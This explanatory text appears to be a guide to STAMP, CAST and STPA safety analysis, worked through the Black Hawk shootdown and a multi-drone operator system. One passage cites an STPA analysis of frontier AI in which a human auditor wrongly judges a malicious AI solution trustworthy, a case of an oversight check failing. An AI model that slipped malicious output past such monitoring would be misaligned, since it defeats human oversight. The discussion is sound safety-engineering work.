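The visual check did not correct this picture. The lead pilot passed at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and testified that he got three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks that made them look like Hinds, and none of the pilots' training images had shown Black Hawks with those tanks. When the accident board had other pilots repeat the pass, they could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each one. The lead pilot asked his wingman for confirmation and heard "Tally two". He took this as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

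All of this makes the pilots' mistake understandable, but it doesn't explain their hurry. The helicopters were slow, posed no threat to the fighters and could not have escaped them. The pilots were supposed to report an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, who, GAO found, had the authority to stop the encounter. The air component's director of operations had repeated this instruction about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. Leveson mentions a possible motive, rivalry with the F-16 pilots who were due in the zone within minutes, but accepts that nobody can establish it, because the pilots faced possible prison sentences and their accounts changed over time. CAST does not remove this difficulty, because any reconstruction of what someone believed depends on testimony, and people who fear punishment have reason to shape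 what they say.

#### The AWACS crew

The controllers had to track every aircraft in the zone and warn the fighters about friendly ones. Many of them believed that helicopters flew only as far as Zakhu and were not really part of the air operation. The en route controller had spoken to the Black Hawks, whose pilots gave their route in code as "Whiskey" to "Lima". He did not know that Lima meant Irbil, and thought the helicopters were still near the edge of the zone. The zone controller had never spoken to them. When the mountains blocked the radar, the helicopters' symbol disappeared from the screens. The surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen at their last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the computer removed the arrow after 60 seconds.

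This was the crew's first day working together. They had done one simulator session instead of the required two, and its outdated material left Black Hawks off the list of friendly aircraft. One controller testified that an instructor had told them not to pay attention to the helicopters. Two instructors were on board to help the new crew, but one was taking a break and the other was asleep. The Airborne Command Element overheard the lead pilot's calls, but thought "engaged" meant the fighters were going down for a closer look. He expected them to consult him before firing.

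Leveson's account does include a little blame. Some of the crew argued that the helicopter pilots should have known which code to use, and she calls this argument an abdication of responsibility.

#### Command

The commanders were responsible for making sure that each service knew about the other's flights. The task force commander believed, with some reason, that the AWACS tracked the helicopters closely. He had flown on the helicopters dozens of times as a passenger and had heard the crews report their positions, with no sign that the controllers were ignoring the messages.

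The Air Force planned its missions weeks ahead, while the Army's helicopter crews often learned their destinations only after they reached Zakhu. The Army sent the next day's flights to the task force's Joint Operations and Intelligence Center each evening, too late for the daily order. This time, the general who commanded the whole operation, including the F-15 pilots, approved the trip to Irbil the day before, and the centre told the Army. But there was no procedure for telling the air component, so the F-15 pilots never heard about the flight.

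#### What the analysis adds

Leveson contrasts her analysis with explanations that stop at the pilots and the AWACS crew, but the Air Force board also looked beyond them. According to GAO, the board's "chain of events" began with the task force's failure to give clear guidance and ended with the F-15 pilots, so investigators who trace a chain of events can reach the top of an organisation. However, the board left out the pilots' duty to report to the Airborne Command Element, and it cited incorrect testimony that this officer had no authority to intervene.

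STAMP did not uncover those omissions. Leveson relied on the GAO review, a book by Scott Snook that began as a doctoral dissertation, and another by Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims. She acknowledges that her fuller analysis was possible only because people outside the military, including relatives, had kept looking for facts. The case shows how STAMP can organise a lot of evidence and point to missing controls, but not that investigators using CAST in 1994 would have found more than the board did.

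Military commands investigated 14 officers, but only the AWACS senior director went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. Meanwhile, the Department of Defense and the Air Force took hundreds of corrective actions. They repaired missing or weak channels in the control structure by putting helicopter flight times in the daily order, having AWACS controllers broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters, and ending most helicopter flights without AWACS coverage.

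### Drift towards high risk

Operation Provide Comfort had run for three years without an accident of this kind. CAST includes a step on changes over time because controls that once worked can weaken gradually.

The written procedure required the en route controller to hand an aircraft over to the zone controller when it entered the zone. Helicopters usually stayed just inside the border for a few minutes, so handing them over and back seemed a waste of effort, and controllers stopped doing it. The shortcut caused no trouble until the day the helicopters flew on to Irbil.

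Leveson also uses the term *asynchronous evolution*, which she takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat, for a change in one part of a system without the matching changes elsewhere. The operation's mission changed in September 1991, when more aircraft arrived and many ground troops left, but nobody updated the plan that assigned responsibilities. A staff member who had kept the Army and the Air Force in touch also left, and nobody took over that duty.

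Bhopal followed a similar course. In her 2004 paper on STAMP, Leveson writes that the plant's safety margin shrank through a series of cuts, without any single decision to make it less safe. A similar leak had done far less harm a year before the disaster. On the night of the disaster, a worker had left out a disk that should have isolated a pipe during washing. Leveson believes something else would have set off an accident if the disk had been in place. Nobody can check that claim, but it explains why she would not think a better rule about disks was enough.

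In October 1993, helicopter pilots in Iraq complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often, and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. A week before the shootdown, there was a meeting about the number of close calls and breaches of flight discipline. These warnings are easier to see in hindsight, because safe organisations also receive complaints and take shortcuts. Drift is easier to recognise if someone has written down what each control depends on. If the shortcut in the AWACS had come with a note that it relied on helicopters staying close to the border, the request to fly to Irbil would have been a reason to suspend it. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends recording such assumptions during design and checking them before every change.

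### Choices that change the result

Two analysts can draw different control structures for the same accident, and the differences can alter whom or what they criticise.

The *system boundary* sets how far the analysis goes. If an investigator looks only at the cockpit, the Black Hawk pilots appear to have broken two rules by using the wrong identification code and staying on the wrong radio channel. If the investigator looks one or two levels higher, these no longer look like errors by the pilots. For at least two years, the Army had received an electronic copy of the daily order that left out the separate code for the zone. The pilots had also been told to stay on the en route channel, as a safety measure, because they lacked the newer radios. Of the accounts Leveson consulted, only Piper's mentioned this instruction. An investigator could also extend the boundary to the defence cuts that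 had left AWACS crews overworked. Haddon's advice to work on the factors that are easiest to change applies here too.

The *level of abstraction* determines what is visible in a control structure. Leveson treats the air component and the Army's coordination centre as single controllers, which she considers sufficient for her purposes, although an official investigation might have to examine individuals. If an analyst drew the whole task force headquarters as one box, nothing would seem to be missing, because the news of the flight to Irbil reached headquarters. Drawing the operations and intelligence centre and the air component separately makes it clear that no arrow connects them. More detail everywhere would make the diagram unreadable, so Leveson advises starting from the hazard and concentrating on the parts of the structure relevant to it.

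*Informal channels* are the easiest to leave out of a diagram. The F-16 squadrons often flew low and wanted to avoid collisions, so their staff had asked for details of the helicopter flights and collected them from a mail pickup point. The F-15 squadron across the street had not asked. A diagram based on official procedures would show all the squadrons as equally uninformed. It would also not explain another of the task force commander's mistakes. He flew F-16s himself, saw the helicopter times at their briefings, and assumed that every squadron had them.

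An informal channel may also matter less than it seems. The en route controller's radar console was broken that day, so he had moved to a seat away from the zone controller. Snook believed this prevented the conversation that might have alerted the zone controller to the helicopters. Leveson doubts it, because the en route controller did not normally hand over helicopters even when the two sat together, and he did not know where the Black Hawks were that morning.

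## Unsafe control actions

After the Black Hawk shootdown, investigators could work backwards from two destroyed helicopters. Engineers who use STPA have no accident to start from. They begin with the losses and work towards the commands that could bring them about. The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
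4. Identify the loss scenarios, which explain how those actions could come about.

An *unsafe control action* (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard when a controller gives or withholds it in a particular context. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) is the first STPA standard that applies across industries. Vernacchia (2025), who chaired the task force that developed it, explains in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that the standard keeps STPA's four steps and lists what analysts must document in each.

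### One operator and a fleet of drones

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied STPA to a fleet of drones with a single human operator. (This is Elias Johnson, not the Kip Johnson of STPA-Coordination.) The operator tells a program, the *fleet controller*, what the mission should achieve, rather than steering the drones. The program then produces a plan for the whole fleet, which the paper calls a *course of action* (COA), and the operator approves or denies it.

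Engineers call this arrangement *supervisory control*. Early studies that Johnson and colleagues cite found that an operator could control only four or five vehicles directly but could supervise about twelve. But a supervising operator depends on a program's plans and has to judge them in time.

Because the paper analyses an abstract model rather than a particular product, its results are relevant to many designs, but it does not specify some numbers, such as how many seconds the operator has to decide.

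### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The analysis starts with three losses:

- L-1: loss of the mission
- L-2: loss of life or permanent disabling injury
- L-3: loss of, or damage to, drones or equipment

The analyst then lists the system states that could lead to these losses and notes which losses each state could cause. The hazards below come from the paper, and reversing each hazard gives the corresponding constraint.

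| Hazard | Possible losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The drones do not complete their mission objectives and tasks | L-1, L-2 | The drones must complete their mission objectives and tasks |
| H-2: A drone loses its structural integrity | L-3 | Every drone must stay structurally intact |
| H-3: The drones violate the minimum or maximum separation | L-1, L-2, L-3 | The drones must stay within the separation limits |

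H-1 is almost the same as the loss of the mission. Leveson and Thomas accept such hazards, and one of their examples is a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission. But the distinction between hazard and loss is much more useful for H-3, because two drones can come too close without colliding.

An organisation can use the links between hazards and losses to decide which results to address first. The drone table links H-2 only to loss of equipment, which looks too narrow. A drone that breaks up over a crowd can kill someone, and hazards are defined in terms of the worst case. For aircraft, Leveson and Thomas link the same hazard to loss of life. A manager who used the drone table to set priorities would see every dangerous command that led only to H-2 as a threat to equipment alone.

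Beginners often list causes instead of hazards. "The battery fails" and "the operator is distracted" are both possible causes of H-3, and an analyst who lists them at this stage may overlook others. "The drones fly unsafely" is too vague because it does not specify which condition is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

A constraint can also cover what should happen once the system is in a hazardous state. For H-3, it might be: "If two drones come closer than the minimum separation, the system must detect this and prevent a collision." The constraint does not mention radar, cameras or any other solution, since choosing one this early could keep the designers from considering a better one.

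### Step 2: the control structure

The drone system has three levels of controllers, with the drones' physical subsystems below them.

| Controller | Responsibilities | Commands to the level below | Feedback from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State the purpose of the mission; make sure the system's actions fit it | Mission intent; approve or deny a COA | Proposed COA; health and status of the fleet |
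| Fleet controller | Monitor the operator's inputs, the drones, the surroundings and the mission; coordinate the drones; deliver approved plans | Mission tasks | Health and status of the drones |
| Flight controller on each drone | Control the drone's position, attitude, path and mission equipment; carry out its tasks | Flight, propulsion and equipment commands | Health and status of the subsystems |

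Each cycle of the upper loop begins when the operator sends the mission intent. The fleet controller combines this intent with its process models of the drones, the surroundings and the mission, and proposes a course of action (COA). The operator compares the proposal with a mental model of the same things and an understanding of how the fleet controller works, then approves or denies it. If the operator approves, the fleet controller sends tasks to the drones, whose reports update its process models and the operator's picture of the fleet.

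The fleet controller's proposal prompts the operator to act, but it counts as feedback, not a command. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the two by authority and purpose. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but cannot give it orders. In the drone system, the operator can reject a proposal, and the fleet controller cannot overrule that decision. The downward arrows show only who may command whom, not whether anyone obeys. Drawing an arrow the wrong way round usually does little harm, because the fourth step also examines missing and late feedback.

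If the design does not exist yet, the analyst can derive the arrows from the responsibilities. The operator has to make sure that the system's actions fit the mission, and so needs a way to stop a bad plan. To use it well, the operator must know what the plan would do, what condition the drones are in, and whether the mission or the surroundings have changed. The paper's diagram shows feedback on the plan and the fleet, but has no separate arrow for news about the weather, other aircraft or changed orders. The operator may hear about these by radio or from a colleague. A designer who noticed the gap would have to decide how the operator should get this news.

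### Step 3: the four types

The analyst now takes each command in turn and asks how it could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four types of UCA. For "approve COA", Johnson and colleagues found the following:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The operator does not approve a COA when it fulfils the flight or mission objectives | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
| Provided | UCA-2: The operator approves a COA when it does not fulfil the flight or mission objectives | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
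| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The operator approves a COA too late, when it will no longer fulfil the flight or mission objectives | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because approval is a single command without a duration | None |

According to the paper, each type may have more examples than these. The third row, for instance, covers only late approvals. An operator could also approve a plan too early, before the drones have finished a task it depends on, or approve two plans in the wrong order.

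UCA-3 overlaps with UCA-2, because a plan that has gone out of date no longer fulfils its objectives when the operator approves it. The separate entry is still useful because UCA-2 focuses on the quality of the plan, while UCA-3 leads the analyst to consider how long a good plan stays valid and what happens while the operator is reading it.

The last row depends on how the designers implement approval. Suppose the drones followed a plan only while the operator held down a switch. Approval would then have a duration, and releasing the switch halfway through a manoeuvre could leave two drones on crossing paths. With separate "start" and "stop" commands, the analyst would find the same danger under "stop", as a command given too early. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise checking every entry marked "not applicable".

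Some commands also carry a quantity or a direction. For example, an operator who states the mission intent might specify an altitude that is too low or too high. These cases belong under "provided", because the operator gives the command but its content is wrong for the context. After "approve", the analyst goes through "deny", "mission intent" and the other controllers' commands in the same way.

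STPA assumes the worst case throughout. Even if the drones have a collision-avoidance system, the analyst still lists the approval of a plan that brings them too close together, because the avoidance system may fail. This prevents a team from dismissing a danger by pointing to a safeguard nobody has examined. It also makes the list longer without showing which entries matter most. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* that an analysis can produce many UCAs, depending on its level of detail and the complexity of the system. They developed a way to rank the UCAs that includes expert judgement and simulation.

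### How to write one, and how not to

Every UCA has five parts. Here is a narrower version of UCA-2:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller | The operator |
| Type | provides |
| Control action | "approve COA" |
| Context | when the COA brings two drones closer than the minimum separation |
| Link to hazards | [H-3] |

The analyst has to specify the context in which a command is dangerous, because a command that was dangerous in every context would not belong in the design. The names used in each unsafe control action should also match those in the control structure. Johnson and colleagues write "operator" in UCA-1 and "pilot" in UCA-2 for the same person, which is harmless here but would confuse readers if the system had both.

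Here is a badly written UCA:

*The operator approves a COA, resulting in a collision.*

This gives the outcome but leaves out the context. An operator cannot follow a rule against approving plans that result in collisions without knowing what to look for beforehand. The corrected version is:

*The operator approves a COA when it brings two drones closer than the minimum separation [H-3].*

Another common mistake is to put a belief in the context, as in "the operator approves a COA in the mistaken belief that the airspace is clear". A corrected version that states the actual condition is "the operator approves a COA when another aircraft is on the drones' route". A mistaken belief is only one possible cause. The operator might have pressed the wrong button, or known about the aircraft and expected it to turn away. An analyst who builds one cause into the UCA is likely to miss the others.

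Published analyses can also mistake a cause of a UCA for the UCA itself. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines, among other things, software that can ask a human auditor to check a suspicious solution. It lists as a UCA that this request "receives feedback that a malicious solution was trustworthy". That is wrong feedback, not an unsafe action by the software. The UCA would be that the software lets the solution run when it is malicious, with the auditor's wrong verdict as a possible cause.

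Once the UCAs are in this form, the analyst can reverse them to obtain constraints on each controller:

- From UCA-2: The operator must not approve a COA that does not fulfil the flight or mission objectives.
- From UCA-3: The operator must approve a COA within a set number of seconds, while it still fulfils the flight or mission objectives.

Leveson and Thomas write "TBD", for "to be determined", where a number is still missing. Together with the constraint from UCA-1, these two sentences require the operator to judge every plan correctly and quickly. Printing them in the operator's manual would achieve little. The designers have to make such judgements possible, for example by showing how long each plan remains valid. The full analysis of the drone system produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

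### Thomas's context tables

Analysts who have only the four types as a guide may still overlook contexts in which a control action is unsafe. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) turned the search for these contexts into a procedure that a computer can partly carry out.

Thomas writes an unsafe control action as four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

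- SC is the source controller, here the operator.
- T is the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action, here "approve COA".
- Co is the context.

The action must also be able to cause at least one of the listed hazards. Analysts consider timing later, as an extra question about the contexts.

A context consists of variables, each with a value. The analyst derives the variables from the hazards. If the first variable has k₁ possible values, the second k₂, and so on up to the nth, the number of contexts is

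k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ.

Suppose the drones are flying an approved plan that would complete the mission, and will continue with it unless the operator approves a new one. The fleet controller proposes a new plan. Three yes-or-no variables define the context: whether the new plan keeps the drones separated, whether it completes the mission, and whether the current plan still keeps them separated. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The analyst must judge both "provided" and "not provided" in each context, for a total of 16 combinations.

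| Row | New plan keeps drones separated | New plan completes the mission | Current plan keeps drones separated | Hazard if the operator approves | Hazard if the operator does not approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | None | H-3 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | H-1 | None |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | H-1 | H-3 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | H-3 | None |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | H-3 | H-3 |
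| 7 | No | No | Yes | H-1, H-3 | None |
| 8 | No | No | No | H-1, H-3 | H-3 |

Ten of the 16 combinations are hazardous, six when the operator approves and four when the operator does not. A computer can generate the rows, but it can fill in the last two columns only with a complete and accurate model of how the system behaves, which rarely exists early in a project. Engineers therefore go through the list and remove the combinations that are not hazardous.

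The table makes UCA-1 more precise. The published version treats withholding approval from a good plan as hazardous. In this example, that is true in row 2 but not in row 1, where the current plan is still safe and the drones can continue. The published version is more general, so it remains useful for other situations, such as a fleet that is waiting in the air and has no plan yet.

Thomas also uses such tables to derive what a controller must do. Let HP mean that providing the command in a given context causes a hazard, HNP that not providing it causes a hazard, and R that the controller must provide it. The requirements then have to satisfy two rules:

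- HP ⇒ not R
- HNP ⇒ R

The operator must approve the plan in row 2 and must not approve it in rows 3, 5 and 7. Either choice is allowed in row 1, so it can depend on other goals, such as saving energy. Rows 4, 6 and 8 have no solution, because the rules both require and forbid approval.

In row 4, two hazards conflict. The new plan gives up the mission, while the current one risks a collision, so an organisation that puts lives first would approve the new plan. In rows 6 and 8, the drones come too close whatever the operator decides about the proposal. Thomas regards it as a fundamental design flaw when action and inaction cause the same hazard. The operator needs another option, such as a command that makes every drone hold its position or land. In the diagram by Johnson and colleagues, the operator has only "mission intent", "approve" and "deny". A real design might well include an emergency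 command, and the table shows why it needs one.

Thomas adds columns for commands that come too early or too late. In row 2, approval is the right decision, but it is hazardous if it comes after the drones have converged. Thomas also prefers to replace vague words about time with a condition. "The robotic arm captures the space vehicle while its thrusters are on" is more useful to an engineer than "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" because it describes something a design can prevent.

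The thesis applies the procedure to a valve in a nuclear power plant that isolates a steam generator from the turbine side. The 16 contexts came from four yes-or-no variables, which were whether a tube in the steam generator had ruptured, whether the water supply pipe leaked, whether the main steam line leaked, and whether other cooling systems were adequate. In seven of the contexts, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas found that earlier safety analyses of the valve might not have covered these seven. Existing controllers took no account of the other cooling systems and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas thought that in one of the seven contexts it might be better to leave the valve open, but left the decision to specialists. A single case study by the procedure's inventor cannot show how often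 the tables uncover something new, but in this case they identified the seven contexts without anyone having to think of them one by one.

The number of rows grows quickly. Ten two-valued variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts. Thomas suggests several ways to keep the work manageable:

- **Group similar conditions.** A controller for train doors does not need separate variables for fire, smoke and toxic gas if passengers have to leave the train in every case. One variable, "emergency", is enough.
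- **Merge rows.** In the drone example, only the current plan matters if the operator does not approve, so eight rows shrink to two. In a table about when train doors must open, the same technique reduces 16 rows to six.
- **Use rules.** At the nuclear plant, closing the valve is always hazardous when other cooling is inadequate. That one rule deals with eight rows at once.

The procedure still depends on the people who choose the variables. If nobody includes a variable for whether there are people below the drones' route, none of the rows will account for them. The values also have to cover every possibility. For a door, they should include "partly open", which is easy to overlook, as well as "open" and "closed".

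Similar caution applies to the four types themselves. Leveson and Thomas call them provably complete, and it is hard to think of a fifth, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But early uses of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after Thomas's procedure had found hazardous actions that earlier analysts had missed. Even with a complete list of types, an analyst may miss some UCAs of each type.

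*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) builds on the tables by proposing to translate UCAs into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. The translation requires defining exactly what "too late" means.

### Human errors and component failures

An unsafe control action may involve a human error or a component failure, but it need not involve either. A *human error*, in the usual sense, means that someone did something wrong by the standards of their job. A UCA means only that a command, or the lack of one, was hazardous in the conditions that actually existed. The following cases from the drone system show the difference:

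| Event | Unsafe control action? | Human error? | Component failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator follows the procedure and approves a plan that brings two drones too close. The display has no means of showing the conflict. | Yes | No | No |
| The operator approves a plan without reading it. The plan happens to be good. | No | Yes | No |
| The fleet controller's computer breaks down and does not send the drones a task that they need to stay apart. | Yes | No | Yes |
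| The operator approves a good plan in time, but a radio breaks and the drones never receive their tasks. | No | No | Yes |

In the first case, the analyst describes the actual conditions and leaves the operator's reasons until the fourth step. This avoids the label "operator error", which would be easy to apply after a collision. Analysts treat software the same way. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, classes the early engine shutdown on the Mars Polar Lander as a UCA, although no component had failed.

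As the second case shows, not every kind of poor work is a UCA. An operator who regularly approves plans unread will eventually approve a bad one, but the habit is a cause of UCA-2, not a UCA itself. In the last case, the drones could collide even though everyone gave the right command. STPA covers such accidents in its fourth step, which examines why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe one might have no effect.

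## Loss scenarios: why a person or a machine acts unsafely

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst adds sensors and actuators, which are not needed in the earlier steps, to the control structure to write loss scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's automatic brakes as their example. The unsafe control action is that the brake controller does not brake during the landing roll. One explanation is that its process model shows the aircraft as already stopped. During anti-skid braking, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving, and the software may treat that reading as a stop.

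Another explanation is that the process model shows the aircraft as still in the air because no touchdown signal arrived. Leveson and Thomas consider this scenario unfinished until the analyst explains the missing signal. The wheels might be sliding on a wet runway, a crosswind landing might produce contradictory signals, a filter might delay the wheel speed reading, or a sensor might be broken. Much of this list resembles the Warsaw overrun. The handbook describes a similar accident in its introduction, so the example illustrates a finished scenario but is not evidence that analysts would have predicted Warsaw.

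### Four places to look

The handbook sorts scenarios by where in the control loop the trouble starts.

*Unsafe controller behaviour* can occur because the controller breaks down, follows a bad procedure, obeys an unsafe order from another controller, or has a wrong process model. In one example, the crew get a warning that the brake controller has a fault, but they leave the controller on because their written procedures do not include switching it off. Controllers also often assume that an earlier command worked. For example, software that has already commanded the brakes once may not do so again, even though the brakes did not respond.

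*Inadequate feedback* includes missing, late or wrong information, and also readings that are accurate but misleading. For example, if an aircraft's wheels lock while it is still sliding, a wheel speed reading of zero is correct but can suggest that the aircraft has stopped.

A command can be lost, delayed or changed in the *control path*. On one military aircraft, a maintenance worker set a mechanical interlock to hold the bomb bay door open while he was in its path. People in the cockpit commanded the door to close, but the interlock held it open. Several hours later the worker released the interlock, the old command took effect, and the door closed on him and killed him.

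The *controlled process* is the last part of the loop where faults can occur. For example, the brakes may work, but a wet runway keeps the aircraft from slowing down.

John Thomas has since turned these classes into a template that produces four broad scenarios for every unsafe control action. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) describes the template. The table applies it to the drone operator who approves a plan that brings two drones closer than the minimum separation. The last column contains illustrations, not findings from the published drone analysis.

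| Class | Broad scenario | One way it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | The display shows the conflict, and the operator approves the plan anyway | The operator expects the drones' collision avoidance to deal with it |
| Feedback | The display does not show the conflict, and the operator approves the plan | The fleet controller used an old position for one drone |
| Control path | The operator does not approve the plan, but the fleet controller registers an approval | The software counts 30 seconds without an answer as a yes |
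| Controlled process | The fleet controller receives a denial, but the drones fly the plan | To save time, it had already sent them their tasks |

The template makes it harder to forget the last two rows, in which the operator does nothing wrong, but the analyst still needs to know the system to fill in the third column.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", instead of writing scenarios. Such a list is little more than an FMEA, and it leaves out how factors combine. An old position, for example, does little harm unless the display fails to mark it as old. To cover security, the analyst also considers whether someone could cause the same problem on purpose, such as by sending the fleet controller false positions.

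### From a scenario to a requirement

Here is the second row of the table as a finished scenario:

*The fleet controller proposes a plan in which drones 3 and 7 pass each other. Drone 7 has a slow radio link, so its last reported position is 20 seconds old. The fleet controller treats this position as current, and the display draws it like all the others. The operator sees two routes that are well apart and approves the plan.*

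At 15 metres per second, drone 7 could be 300 metres from where the display shows it. The operator has read the display correctly, so more training in reading it would not help. The scenario leads to requirements such as these:

- R-1: The fleet controller must not plan from a position more than T seconds old.
- R-2: The display must mark every position that is out of date.
- R-3: After an approval, the fleet controller must check the separation again with the latest positions before it sends out tasks, and must tell the operator if it withholds them.

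The designers can calculate T. Suppose that the fleet controller leaves a margin m on top of the minimum separation, that the drones fly at a speed of at most v, and that both positions may be equally old. Each drone can then be up to vT away from its assumed position, so the real gap can be 2vT smaller than planned. The margin has to cover this:

2vT ≤ m, so T ≤ m / (2v).

With a margin of 60 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second, T is 2 seconds. An engineer can test R-1 in a simulator by delaying one drone's reports by three seconds and checking that the fleet controller does not plan from them.

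Analysts keep a record that links each requirement to its scenario, the unsafe control action, the hazard and the losses. Anyone who later wants to raise T to 10 seconds to save radio capacity can use the record to see what that would put at risk. Scenarios can also supply warning signs for daily operation. Here, staff could count late position reports and investigate a rise before two drones come too close.

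R-1 is better than R-2 because it removes the cause, whereas R-2 gives a busy operator one more thing to notice. Leveson and Thomas criticise projects that discover design flaws late and then rely on operators to catch the consequences.

When a link is slow, R-1 may prevent the fleet controller from proposing any plan, which leaves the operator with nothing to approve even if the drones are already on converging routes. The analyst therefore has to take new requirements back through the third step, which in this case shows again the need for a command that makes every drone hold its position.

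### What "operator error" hides

For people, the handbook's main classes are only a start. France, in *Engineering for humans*, a master's thesis at MIT from 2017, observes that STPA makes analysts consider the conditions behind an error but gives them little help in understanding why people behave as they do. Her extension divides the human controller into three parts:

- how the person chooses an action
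- what the person believes about the process and its surroundings
- how the person forms and updates those beliefs

France developed the method on a car that parks itself. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), from a joint project of General Motors and MIT, shows the steps. The unsafe control action is the driver not braking when the car is parking itself and the computer does not react to an obstacle. The analysts first listed what the driver needs to know: whether the system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Then they looked for ways the driver's belief about each could be wrong, and for choices that could go wrong even if every belief was right.

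| Part of the model | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Belief about the system's state | The driver thinks the system is on, but it has switched itself off |
| Belief about the system's behaviour | The driver thinks it is reacting and will brake |
| Belief about the surroundings | The driver sees no obstacle, or sees one and does not realise that it is in the car's path |
| Updating of beliefs | The system switched itself off, and the driver did not notice, or noticed and did not understand the change |
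| Choice of action | The driver knows all the facts but does not know that the brake pedal still works, tries to switch the system off instead, or is still waiting for it to react |

An accident report could say "the driver failed to brake" in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A clearer signal helps the driver who did not notice that the system was off. It does not help the driver who is waiting for the system to brake, who needs to know how late it normally brakes or needs a system that brakes earlier.

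Green and colleagues also distinguish between holding a wrong belief and knowing that you don't know. A driver who is unsure whether someone is behind the car may look, while one who feels certain that nobody is there probably won't.

*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applied the extension to pilots' attempts to recover from a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447. Ice had blocked a pressure probe, so the autopilot lost its airspeed reading and switched itself off. The electronic flight controls kept working, but in a mode without their usual protection against a stall. Pilots in this position have to revise their beliefs about who is flying and what the controls will prevent, while some of the instruments they need for this are unreliable.

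Some cars have a gear lever that springs back to the same position after every shift, so its position does not show which gear the car is in. Thomas (2018) recounts that the US road safety regulator found one such lever unintuitive, with "poor tactile and visual feedback". A design like this can contribute to a driver getting out without selecting "park", even though the driver may seem careless. The Audi A8 had a similar lever, but its software applied the parking brake automatically if the driver got out, so keeping the car from rolling away did not depend on making drivers more careful.

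Thomas goes further and calls human error a property of the system, no longer of the human. Stoll (2020) uses the remark as an epigraph in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*. Thomas's claim is too strong in general, because two people with the same display and training can act differently. It is still good advice for designers, who can change the display but can rarely choose the person using it. Stoll's study, supervised partly at the German Aerospace Center, applied France's extension to the safety pilot of an unmanned aircraft and derived recommendations for design, operation and training.

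The extension yields possible explanations, not evidence that people will behave in these ways. Green and colleagues see it as an advantage that engineers can use it before they have a prototype or a detailed simulation. Once they have one, they need to test the explanations with real drivers or pilots. France's model also puts the person at the top of the control structure. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) accepts this for people who supervise a machine, as the drone operator does, but looks for a different approach when driver and car share control.

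### Prompts from human factors research

Analysts who use France's method still have to think of the explanations themselves, and most engineers have little training in *human factors*, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape design. Harrington's thesis, also from MIT, offers analysts ready-made prompts and extends France's work from operators to managers, regulators and others higher up in the control structure.

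Harrington adapts Thomas's general model of a controller to people. Unlike a program, which can use all the data it receives, people have limited attention and must select what to use. Their responses depend on the goal of the moment, rather than on a mode as a machine's do. Two doctors with the same patient and the same test results may choose different treatments if one is trying to cut costs. The model also includes responsibilities, because a hospital manager may know that a ward is short of nurses but have no authority to hire any.

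Harrington drew on research on each part of the model to write 113 prompts with blanks for the controller, the command and the context. Of these, 46 cover unsafe controller behaviour, 33 cover inadequate feedback, and 17 each cover the control path and the controlled process. One prompt describes a person who has to verify some information, rarely finds a mistake, and begins to skip the check to save time. This fits the drone operator well, because reading each plan closely will seem like wasted effort after several hundred good ones. A separate program that checks the separation would be a better remedy than telling the operator to stay alert, which would be a weak one.

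The thesis applies the prompts to the regulation of home medical tests. The unsafe control action is that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too late in ordering a manufacturer to correct a faulty test. An earlier study had found six scenarios for it, and Harrington added 11. In one, doctors discover wrong results when they repeat a test, but nobody requires them to report it, and they cannot tell whether the patient used the test properly. In another, the FDA receives complaints but waits for more evidence, because even a good test gives some wrong results, and the manufacturer keeps selling the faulty test in the meantime.

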